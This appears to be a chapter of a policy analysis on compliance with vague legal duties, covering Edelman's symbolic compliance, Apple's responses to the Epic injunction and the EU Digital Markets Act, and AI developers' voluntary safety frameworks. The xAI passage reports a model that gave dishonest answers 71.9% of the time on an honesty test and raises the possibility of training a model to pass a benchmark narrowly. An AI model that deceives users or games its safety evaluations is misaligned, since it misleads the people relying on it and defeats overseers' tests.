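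The delayed and restricted releases that Rost reports are some evidence that these motives affect AI companies. At least where the decision rested on a voluntary framework, a developer faced no legal sanction for breaking its own policy, so the inequality predicts evasion whenever release was profitable. These companies held back, and they may have done so from conviction or from fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. The public record seldom shows which. The EU cases are weaker evidence. Firms carried out most of the remedies in full, but they may have acted either in good faith or from fear of the large fines the Commission can impose for disobedience.

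Laboratory evidence shows that people's sense of fairness can outweigh their financial interest. Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder had students act as buyers and sellers. Sellers competed for a contract that either fixed the price or let the buyer choose it later from a range. After the sale, a seller could lower the quality within the contract's terms, which Hart calls "shading". Shading cost the seller a little and the buyer a lot, so a purely self-interested seller would never do it. Sellers rarely shaded under the fixed price, even though it left them almost no profit. Many did under the flexible contract, apparently because they resented the price the buyer had picked. In a later version, buyers could explain beforehand how they would set the price, and the flexible contract worked better.

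The experiment is better evidence about resentment than about honesty, because shading would have cost sellers money, so those who treated the buyer well gave up nothing. It suggests that a firm that thinks a duty is unfair may comply worse than the inequality predicts, and that it may be worth consulting firms about a duty or explaining it to them beforehand. Companies may not react as students do, because a company's shareholders and lawyers may not share a manager's resentment.

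### When documents come to count as compliance

All four causes so far depend on someone at the firm seeing an advantage in falling short. The sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how a duty can lose its effect even when no one does. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarising Edelman's 1992 article, explains that the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. They responded by opening equal-opportunity offices, writing anti-discrimination policies and setting up grievance procedures. Edelman (2016) calls the result symbolic compliance. The offices and documents signal that the employer takes the law seriously, whether or not they change how managers treat people.

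Structures such as grievance procedures spread until managers, lawyers and finally judges took them as signs of compliance. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues call this legal endogeneity, meaning that the courts' idea of compliance comes partly from the organisations they are judging. This can happen without anyone intending it. A personnel director may set up a grievance procedure in good faith, a lawyer may honestly advise that it protects the company, and a judge who once ran a large organisation may find it reassuring.

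In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) measured judges' deference to employers' compliance structures, such as anti-harassment policies and progressive discipline systems. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 types of structure in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. The study counted a judge as deferring when the judge treated a structure as evidence against discrimination without seriously examining whether it worked.

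In one case, a company's harassment policy told the employee to complain to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused, and did not promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

By 1999, judges in more than 35% of district court opinions deferred to at least one employer structure, such as a policy, without examining whether it was adequate, up from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s. Each structure accepted this way was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of even a partial win for the employee. A structure that the judge had examined and found adequate was associated with about 70% lower odds, so an unexamined policy helped employers almost as much as a sound one.

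Judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards, and Krieger and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out with their data. But the effect was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more, which is hard to explain if judges were only looking for an excuse. The order may not matter much for the law's effect, because employers learn from either kind of ruling that a weak policy will protect them.

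Offices and documents created for compliance sometimes have a real effect. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research in which agreements that set concrete goals and timetables, and held the employer accountable for them, increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. According to the review *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law* does not settle when symbolic structures become effective.

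AI safety law meets the conditions that Edelman describes. Its central terms are unsettled, developers supply most of the working definitions, and the visible signs of compliance are safety frameworks, system cards (reports published with models) and internal safety teams. An official with little experience of testing models could easily learn what good practice looks like from developers' own documents. Larger fines would not solve this. If courts accept the documents as compliance, they find no breach, so *p* is close to zero whatever the size of *F*. A larger *F* then mainly gives developers a reason to spend more on the documents.

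## How Apple answered orders to let developers point users elsewhere

Outsiders rarely learn why managers chose one way of complying over another, but in Apple's dispute with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, a federal judge made Apple hand over the documents in which its staff had planned their response to her order. EU law imposed a very similar duty on Apple at almost the same time, in more explicit words, so we can roughly compare the two cases to see how much wording matters.

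Both cases are about "steering", which means telling an app's users that they can pay somewhere else. When someone buys digital goods in an iPhone app, such as a subscription or game currency, Apple normally handles the payment and keeps 30%. Apple's rules also forbade developers from using the app to encourage users to pay another way.

### An injunction that did not mention fees

Judge Milan Smith (2025) recounts the history of the case in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Epic sued Apple in 2020. In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims but found that Apple's steering rules violated California's unfair competition law because they kept users from making an informed choice. Her injunction barred Apple from "prohibiting" developers from putting in their apps "buttons, external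 links, or other calls to action that direct customers to purchasing mechanisms" besides Apple's own.

The injunction's wording closely matches Apple's own guidelines for developers, which ban the same "buttons, external links, or other calls to action", as quoted in the European Commission's *Case DMA.100109* (2025). The injunction cancelled that ban and went no further. It did not mention a commission on linked purchases. Smith writes that this was presumably because Apple did not allow such purchases at the time.

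### How Apple designed its response

In May 2023, after losing its first appeal, Apple compared two proposals. Under the first, it would charge no commission on linked purchases but would restrict the links' wording, appearance and placement. Under the second, it would lift most of those restrictions and charge 27%. Apple studied how each would affect its revenue, then combined the commission from the second with the restrictions from the first.

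The 27% commission applied to anything a user bought within seven days of following a link. It was Apple's usual 30% less a 3% discount for the cost of handling payments, which Apple believed was too small to persuade many developers to use links. On a $10 purchase through Apple's system, a developer kept $7.00. On a linked purchase, the developer would pay Apple $2.70 and cover its own processing costs from the remaining $7.30. Apple knew that these costs would exceed 30 cents, leaving the developer with less than $7.00.

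Apple's restrictions made links harder to find and use. Developers had to choose from five templates, and the "button" could not have a visible outline or background. A link could appear only once in an app, and never on a page where users could buy through Apple. It could not log users in automatically. Anyone who tapped it saw a warning, in large bold type, that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web.

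Some customers drop out at each extra step, which Apple's staff called "breakage". They calculated the "tipping point" at which breakage would make linking cost developers more than staying with Apple's payment system.

Apple launched the plan on 16 January 2024, the day the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal. The injunction took effect the next day. Gonzalez Rogers later found no evidence that any developer had chosen to link out and pay the 27% commission.

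### The evidence of intent

Two months later, Epic asked the judge to enforce the injunction. At a hearing in May 2024, the judge came to suspect that Apple was withholding how it had made its decision and offering a "reverse-engineered, litigation-ready justification." She ordered the company to produce all its documents about the plan. Apple claimed legal privilege over many of them, but withdrew or lost most of those claims.

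The documents showed staff discussing how to make the warning "scarier". They chose the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary", and showed the developer's name instead of the app's because that was "even worse". Apple told the court that the restrictions protected users' privacy and security. But it let developers use links with automatic login for other purposes, and required no warning before purchases of physical goods. One of Apple's witnesses could think of no reason for the invisible button other than to stifle competition.

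Apple also relied on a report by a consulting firm, Analysis Group, to justify the commission. The report was dated January 2024, but the record suggested that Apple had picked the rate in July 2023. Gonzalez Rogers called Apple's reliance on the report "a sham".

On 30 April 2025 she held Apple in civil contempt. She found that it had wilfully violated the injunction and tried to mislead her about its reasons. She also referred the company and one of its officers for criminal investigation. Her order barred Apple from charging any commission on purchases outside the app, from restricting how links looked or where they appeared, and from showing users anything more than a neutral message as they left.

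On appeal, Apple argued that it had told the court about its plan, and that choosing the best option for its shareholders was not bad faith. The second argument has some force, since a firm with several lawful ways to comply may pick the most profitable. But Gonzalez Rogers had found that Apple considered whether it would be complying at every step, and put revenue first each time. The Ninth Circuit let her findings stand.

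Without Apple's internal documents, Epic could have shown that the terms were unattractive and that developers were not using them. That would have been good evidence that Apple had complied in form only, but weak evidence of bad faith. Even with a judge willing to demand the documents, the contempt ruling came more than 15 months after the injunction took effect.

### What the appeals court upheld and reversed

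The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding on 11 December 2025. Smith's opinion held that two of the restrictions openly breached the injunction. Apple had to allow buttons and "other calls to action", but it allowed only invisible buttons and five fixed templates. The court assumed that the other link restrictions complied with the injunction's literal words, but still found Apple in contempt because it had designed them to defeat the injunction.

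Whether the commission violated the injunction was a harder question, because the injunction did not mention commissions. The court found that it did, partly because to "prohibit" something can mean to "severely hinder" it, and a commission that no rational developer would pay has that effect. The opinion also compares Apple with Maryland, which tried to tax the national bank that Congress had created. The Supreme Court ruled against Maryland in 1819, reasoning that a power to tax was a power to destroy.

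The court's second reason came from *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949), in which the Supreme Court held that a firm can be held in contempt even if the order did not specifically forbid its scheme. Otherwise, the firm could respond to each new order with another scheme.

The court nevertheless reversed the ban on any commission. The ban did not compensate Epic, and a civil contempt sanction meant to compel obedience must let the offender end it by obeying, which a permanent ban did not. The ban also went further than the injunction, which in the court's view barred only prohibitive commissions. The court changed the rules on links too, so Apple may now stop developers from making their links more prominent than its own payment option but must allow them equal prominence.

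Smith suggested that the judge could set a lawful fee by letting Apple recover the costs genuinely necessary to coordinate the links, plus some payment for the intellectual property the links directly used, but nothing for security and privacy features. Smith also suggested that Apple charge nothing until the judge had approved a figure. Delay would then cost Apple money, whereas Apple had benefited from a slow dispute while the 27% plan was in force.

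### The "spirit" question at the Supreme Court

Apple appealed again, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear part of the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) sets out the question, which is whether a court may hold a party in civil contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction is silent about the conduct. Apple argues that the order must "clearly and unambiguously" forbid the precise conduct. The justices declined to hear a second question, whether the injunction could protect developers other than Epic.

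Apple's defense rests mainly on fair notice. It argues that it should not be punished for violating the "spirit" of an injunction, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. In the Ninth Circuit, it relied on a federal rule that requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. Apple also claimed that Gonzalez Rogers's 2021 ruling expressly permitted a commission. The Ninth Circuit replied that the passage Apple cited concerned in-app purchases.

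The Ninth Circuit's opinion gives the fair-notice argument some support. The court accepted that the injunction's text "does not address commissions at all" and that some commission would be lawful, but it did not say at what level a commission becomes prohibitive. A company that wanted to charge 10% could not have told from the injunction whether that was allowed.

Apple's plan was not a borderline case, because Apple believed its discount was too small to make links worthwhile for many developers and added restrictions whose effect on sales it had measured. It could also have asked the judge about a commission before launching the plan. Under *McComb*, a firm that takes a calculated risk bears the burden of an order's uncertainty, and the Ninth Circuit applied that rule to Apple. The court also recognises a narrow defence for firms that act on a good-faith and reasonable reading of an order,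 which protects at least some honest mistakes.

Epic argues that there is "no fair ground of doubt" that Apple deliberately tried to circumvent the injunction, using the standard the Supreme Court set in *Taggart*. Epic calls Apple's proposed test "extreme" and predicts "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*).

Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia, led by Utah, support Epic, as do Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). Apple's test would make it harder for states to enforce the injunctions they win. Spotify and Microsoft have a commercial interest in how Apple treats other firms' apps. Microsoft now supports a contempt order that rests partly on an injunction's purpose, although in 1997 it relied on a literal reading of a court order to defend an unusable version of Windows without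 a browser.

A win might not clear Apple completely. The two open breaches do not depend on the injunction's spirit, and the justices could decide that a prohibitive commission falls within the ordinary meaning of "prohibit". The general rule matters more to other firms than whether Apple is cleared. If courts can find contempt only in the precise conduct an order names, judges will have to predict every way around the order. Cosnita-Langlais considered that close to impossible for an agency drafting a remedy.

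Gonzalez Rogers refused to pause her proceedings while the Supreme Court considered the contempt order, but the Court then ordered a short pause (Law360's *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court*). In late November 2026, supporters were still filing briefs and the Court had not ruled.

### "Free of charge" in the EU

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes a fixed list of duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Apple had to comply from 7 March 2024, about seven weeks after the US injunction took effect. Article 5(4) requires gatekeepers to let businesses, "free of charge", promote offers to their users and conclude contracts with them, whether or not they do so on the gatekeeper's platform.

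According to the European Commission's decision, the Commission's original 2020 proposal did not include the three words. Member states' governments added them during the negotiations because, as a March 2022 note explains, a gatekeeper could otherwise get around the duty by charging a commission high enough to make it ineffective. EU legislators had therefore anticipated Apple's American plan almost two years before the company launched it.

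Apple charged a commission in the EU anyway. Under the terms it introduced for the Act, a developer could include a link but owed Apple 17% of whatever the user bought within the next seven days, or 10% if it was a small developer. It might also owe €0.50 for each user beyond the first million who installed the app in a given year. Linking was again three percentage points cheaper than using Apple's payment system under the same terms. Apple still banned developers from telling users about a cheaper price elsewhere without giving a link. Music streaming apps had separate terms, with a standard commission of 27% on subscriptions that began through a link. Apple also took a commission when those subscriptions renewed automatically, at a rate that fell to 12% from the second year.

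Developers could also stay on the old terms, which had no installation fee but banned steering users elsewhere. Apple argued that the Commission should judge the two sets of terms together, since any developer who wanted to steer users could choose the terms that allowed it. The Commission replied that every set of terms had to comply, and that the choice was not genuine because the terms allowing links could cost more.

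The main dispute was over which acts the phrase "free of charge" modified. Apple argued that it covered communicating and promoting offers but not concluding contracts, so Apple could still take a share of the resulting sales. It called the phrase a limited, last-minute addition that could not have been meant to regulate prices. The Commission answered that the phrase comes before the whole list of permitted acts and applies to all of them. It admitted that the French and German versions might be ambiguous, but found the Spanish and several others clear. It also relied on the purpose of the duty, reasoning that developers steer users in order to make sales, so a fee on each sale is in practice a fee for steering.

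The Commission had the better argument, given the 2022 note, but the Act was less clear than the words "free of charge" suggest. Its preamble recognises that a gatekeeper may have received payment for helping a developer acquire a customer, and the Commission accepts that Apple may charge for this. In *The price of free in EU digital law*, Schrepel (2026) counted 161 rules in EU digital legislation that make something free and found that 125 of them, including this one, do not address other charges, such as a commission on the sale that follows. The Act also contains a general clause against circumvention.

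### New fees after the fine

On 23 April 2025, a week before the American contempt order, the Commission found Apple in breach and fined it €500 million (European Commission, *Daily News*, 2025). Apple had 60 days to comply before further penalties began to accumulate, according to a passage quoted by 9to5Mac.

In June, Apple announced new terms that relaxed the limits on links but split its charge into several fees. MacRumors' *Apple's Latest App Store Changes Satisfy EU, No More Fines Coming* (2025) lists a 2% fee for acquiring the customer, a 5% technology commission, and a fee for App Store services of either 5% or 13%. Developers who chose the cheaper level of service lost features such as automatic updates and user reviews. The standard fees added up to 12% or 20%. A developer that wanted the full service could therefore pay a higher percentage than the 17% for which the Commission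 had just fined Apple, though without the old charge per installation. Apple said the technology commission reflected its continuing investment in tools for developers (MacTech's *Apple announces lots of changes* (2025)).

The dispute was not over. Apple has blamed the Commission for part of the delay, saying it blocked changes Apple had proposed. The Commission may have caused some of the delay, because a company that has just paid a large fine has good reason to wait for approval before changing its terms again. But this does not explain the original 17% commission, which Apple introduced itself. Apple had also published draft terms with looser rules on links in August 2024, and had not adopted them when the Commission ruled eight months later.

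Apple and the Commission reached an understanding in August 2026. The new terms, which took effect on 1 October, set a standard commission of 15% on linked purchases and 26% on purchases through Apple's payment system. Smaller developers and some others pay 10% and 15%, respectively. Apple (2026) says the changes "resolve Apple's disagreements with the Commission" over business terms. According to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), a Commission spokesperson welcomed the changes and said the Commission would monitor how Apple carried them out, but this is not a formal finding that Apple now complies.

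| Terms | Standard charge on a linked purchase | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US, from January 2024 | 27% | Contempt order, April 2025 |
| EU, from March 2024 | 17%, plus a possible fee per installation | €500 million fine, April 2025 |
| US, under the contempt order of April 2025 | None | Appeals court reversed the permanent ban, December 2025 |
| EU, announced June 2025 | 12% or 20% | Apple replaced the terms in October 2026 |
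| EU, from October 2026 | 15% | Commission welcomed the terms and is monitoring them |

Apple's commercial opponents say that it is still breaking the law. The *Open Letter* (2026) from the Coalition for App Fairness, whose members include Epic and the dating company Match Group, argues that the new terms do not comply with the Act. Seventeen other organisations also signed it. The coalition objects to the 15% commission because it "is not zero", as reported in Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple’s new EU App Store terms still breach the DMA* (2026). A publishers' group whose members also sell through apps calls the fees unacceptable (Moschakis, *Publishers warn Apple’s new App Store terms preserve excessive fees*, 2026). The head of Aptoide, a rival app store, was less critical, telling Xinhua that ending the installation fee could make competition fairer.

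These opponents would all gain from lower fees, but the wording of the Act supports their position. In its 2025 decision, the European Commission wrote that the price for steering and the sales that follow "is zero". A 15% fee on all linked sales is hard to reconcile with that, unless the Commission now regards the fee as payment for something else, such as acquiring the customer.

The new terms make steering more practical. Developers on the standard rates now save 11 percentage points by using a link, compared with three under Apple's American plan. If their processing costs are well below 11%, they can charge users less and still earn more than they would through in-app purchase, provided that few enough customers abandon the purchase. A court using the Ninth Circuit's test might find that this commission is not prohibitive.

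### How much the wording changed

The American injunction did not mention fees, and Apple used that omission to protect its revenue. Its documents leave little doubt that this was deliberate. The EU's legislators had closed that gap in the text of their law, yet Apple charged a commission from the first day. The first rulings against Apple came within a week of each other, about 13 months after the EU duty began and 15 months after the injunction took effect, so the explicit EU text saved only about two months.

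The Commission could establish a breach more easily because almost any charge on steered sales was unlawful, so it did not have to show that 17% was too much. Gonzalez Rogers had to decide that 27% amounted to a prohibition, and she relied heavily on Apple's own analysis. Epic's case would have been considerably weaker if Apple had kept no such records or had kept them privileged.

After those first rulings, the American case produced the stricter result, at least for a time. Gonzalez Rogers wrote the new terms herself and set the fee at zero. The Commission ordered Apple to end the breach and explain how it would comply, which left the company to design the next two sets of fees. According to Xinhua's account of the European dispute, Apple accompanied each concession with new terms that helped it keep its market position. Who writes the replacement terms may therefore matter as much as how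 clearly the original duty is worded.

The comparison is limited because it involves one company defending an important source of income, and the two authorities had different powers and procedures. Apple might have resisted longer in Europe under a vaguer text. The cases show that explicit wording was not enough to secure prompt compliance, but not how much worse vague wording would have been.

The same gap could easily appear in an AI safety law. Suppose a statute forbids frontier developers to ban outside researchers from testing their models, but doesn't cover price or contract terms. A developer could charge more than any university can afford, or require researchers to get its approval before publishing. Adding "free of charge" to the statute would fix the price problem. But the developer could still set the contract terms, and if a regulator took a year to reject them, researchers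 might gain access only after the developer had replaced the model.

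## Voluntary AI commitments and the power to amend them

AI developers wrote most of their safety promises themselves and can rewrite any that become inconvenient, whereas a judge and a legislature wrote the duties that Apple had to work around. Two studies from 2025 tried to assess the developers' promises. One looked for public evidence that companies had kept their White House pledges, and the other graded the text of their safety frameworks.

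### Public evidence on the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the Biden administration's commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the pledges' own wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if it had published the evidence itself by the end of 2024.

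The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the pledges. If so, their high scores are weak evidence that the pledges changed anything.

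Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average score is 17% in one part of the study and 23% in another, because Palantir has full marks on this commitment in the tables but is listed in the text among the companies with none. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Companies did little better on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and eight scored zero. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but companies that don't make audio or image models got full marks automatically.

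The study scores companies on what they disclosed publicly, but only one of the eight commitments promised public disclosure. A zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without disclosing it. Companies also have a good reason not to publish details of their security. Some scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

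Two researchers independently scored 480 combinations of company and question, and disagreed on 117, about a quarter. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges. When careful readers disagree this often, a company has plenty of defensible readings to choose from.

### What the safety frameworks promise

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, graded the frameworks that 12 companies had published after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how each company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. A firm promise ("we will") earned a higher score than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

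Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The standard is deliberately high, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could promise much more using provisions that already exist. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and SaferAI discloses that it had contributed to G42's framework.

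Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These grades measure what companies promise rather than what they do, so a careful company that publishes little scores worse than a careless one with a detailed document. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to act on what they write, which makes ambitious promises easier to make. They also list six companies that had committed to publishing a framework but had not done so, a breach that anyone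 can check.

Unlike the European Commission's study of antitrust remedies, neither AI study establishes whether companies carried out their promises, let alone whether the promises worked.

### Two disputes about following a framework

The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has examined how companies acted in individual cases. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two of these cases and the companies' explanations.

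In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a coding model, which often acts on its own. This looks like an open breach, because the framework had no exemption for specialised models. xAI's reading would be much stronger if it had written one in beforehand.

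xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a rate of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be the rate of dishonest answers if it fell "just below the threshold".) This model complied. The result says more about the limit than about the model, since xAI had chosen a number that allows a model to lie almost half the time. Nothing in Gallagher's account shows that xAI trained the model to pass narrowly, although a single published benchmark makes that easy.

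The Google case depends on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google committed to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for difficult problems. The upgraded version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had carried out further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation.

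Gallagher's inference that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along is plausible but unproven. Google's first answer was weak even if accurate, because the framework's trigger is an increase in performance, whatever the underlying model is called. If the second answer is true, Google may have done what it promised, but outsiders could not tell because Google had pointed them to the evaluation of the older model.

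### Amendment as a way out

A developer can rewrite its own framework, unlike a firm under a court order, which cannot rewrite the order. If the developer does so before releasing a model, it has complied under any interpretation of the framework. Amending a framework is therefore different from breaching a duty or exploiting an ambiguity in it, and a study of compliance will not detect the amendment.

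Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several others. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final version in August. A company may fairly change a draft, but the timing makes this change look questionable.

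Google DeepMind had defined one of its danger thresholds as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, giving double the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In the next version of its safety framework, it referred only to "historical rates" and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, though they caution that a company may simplify a public document without changing what it does internally.

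Anthropic's amendments are easier to follow because it keeps a public log. According to Anthropic (2026), the company finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic recorded the deletion in the policy's own changelog, but its public log lists only the looser commitment that replaced it.

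Anthropic made another change in May 2025, when it first activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards against weapons-related misuse and the theft of model weights. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) removed "sophisticated" insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The term covers employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The public documents do not show whether it was an honest clarification of a standard that the company was about to apply for the first time, or whether the company had realised that it could not meet the old standard.

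### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

These were small changes compared with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The earlier versions rested on "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would apply defined safeguards if a model reached a defined level of capability, and would stop if it could not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces this commitment to pause back to the first version in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

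| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Use equally strong interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of comparable models until security is adequate | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Requirements tied to capability thresholds, though Anthropic had not yet defined the higher levels | A published roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
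| Reporting on risk | Summaries of the relevant reports when Anthropic deploys a model | A full risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Changing the policy | The board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; Anthropic publishes the change before it takes effect | The same approval; Anthropic publishes the change on or before the day it takes effect |

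The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Version 3.0 did not remove every firm duty, since Anthropic still promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. The policy is still voluntary because Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy SB 53.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

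Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Anthropic deserves some credit for avoiding compliance in form only, but the public still lost the promise to pause.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' reply

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped design the original policy, published a personal defence of the new version (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned throughout that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

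Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted judgement by creating "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher), because the alternative was a very expensive slowdown while competitors kept building. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had described the policy differently. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled that in almost every conversation, employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said outsiders should hold Anthropic accountable for it. The commenter added that Karnofsky himself had been clear and consistent. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report advocating if-then commitments.

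Karnofsky is right about the text. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. But the first page describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, and few readers would expect a footnote to undo that. Anthropic also revised the policy before the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead. It wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

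The argument about pressure is stronger. A strict rule is dangerous if the people who decide whether it applies work for the company it would restrict, because they face pressure to decide that it doesn't. Removing the consequence relieves that pressure, but having someone outside the company decide would also relieve it and would keep the rule.

None of this is evidence of bad faith. Anthropic changed the policy openly and gave reasons it could reasonably believe. The critics object that people relied on a promise the company could withdraw on its own, and Karnofsky largely concedes this in his defence.

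### When a rival's conduct relaxes the duty

A developer can also write an exception into its framework, which it can then use without amending the framework. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses at three companies. Anthropic had the footnote in version 2.2. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic scenario possible, so a model no worse than one already available does not reach it. Google DeepMind compares some risks with those of widely available models, and since the third version of its framework it has been able to justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors have already created.

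These clauses make sense for each company on its own. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, a developer that withholds a second model that has it achieves little and loses customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warns that fixed thresholds would put careful developers at a disadvantage. But suppose three companies have such a clause, and a fourth, which has no framework, releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The other three may then weaken their own safeguards without violating their policies, so the least careful company sets the standard for everyone.

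Anthropic rewrote its clause in version 3.0 so that rivals' conduct can raise its duties as well as lower them. It promised to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all the competitors who have or will soon have one can show that they have contained the catastrophic risk. Neither promise applies in a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is roughly the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

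In such a race, Anthropic must explain its reasoning in a risk report. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust can refuse, which makes its approval a real check. But the board could remove this requirement by amending the policy, and it only has to consult the trust to do so.

Antitrust decrees rarely work this way. Live Nation could not have defended a threat to a venue by showing that a rival promoter made threats too. The difference is partly justified, because a venue is better off with one fewer company threatening it, while one developer's restraint may do little for public safety if an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere.

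### Evidence that voluntary commitments can work

Developers have sometimes followed their own policies even when doing so was burdensome. Anthropic says that it built increasingly accurate filters for weapons-related content to meet its ASL-3 standard, and that it applied the safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. A company trying to do the least it could defend under the policy would have waited for proof. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

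Amendments can also strengthen a policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where it had not promised to.

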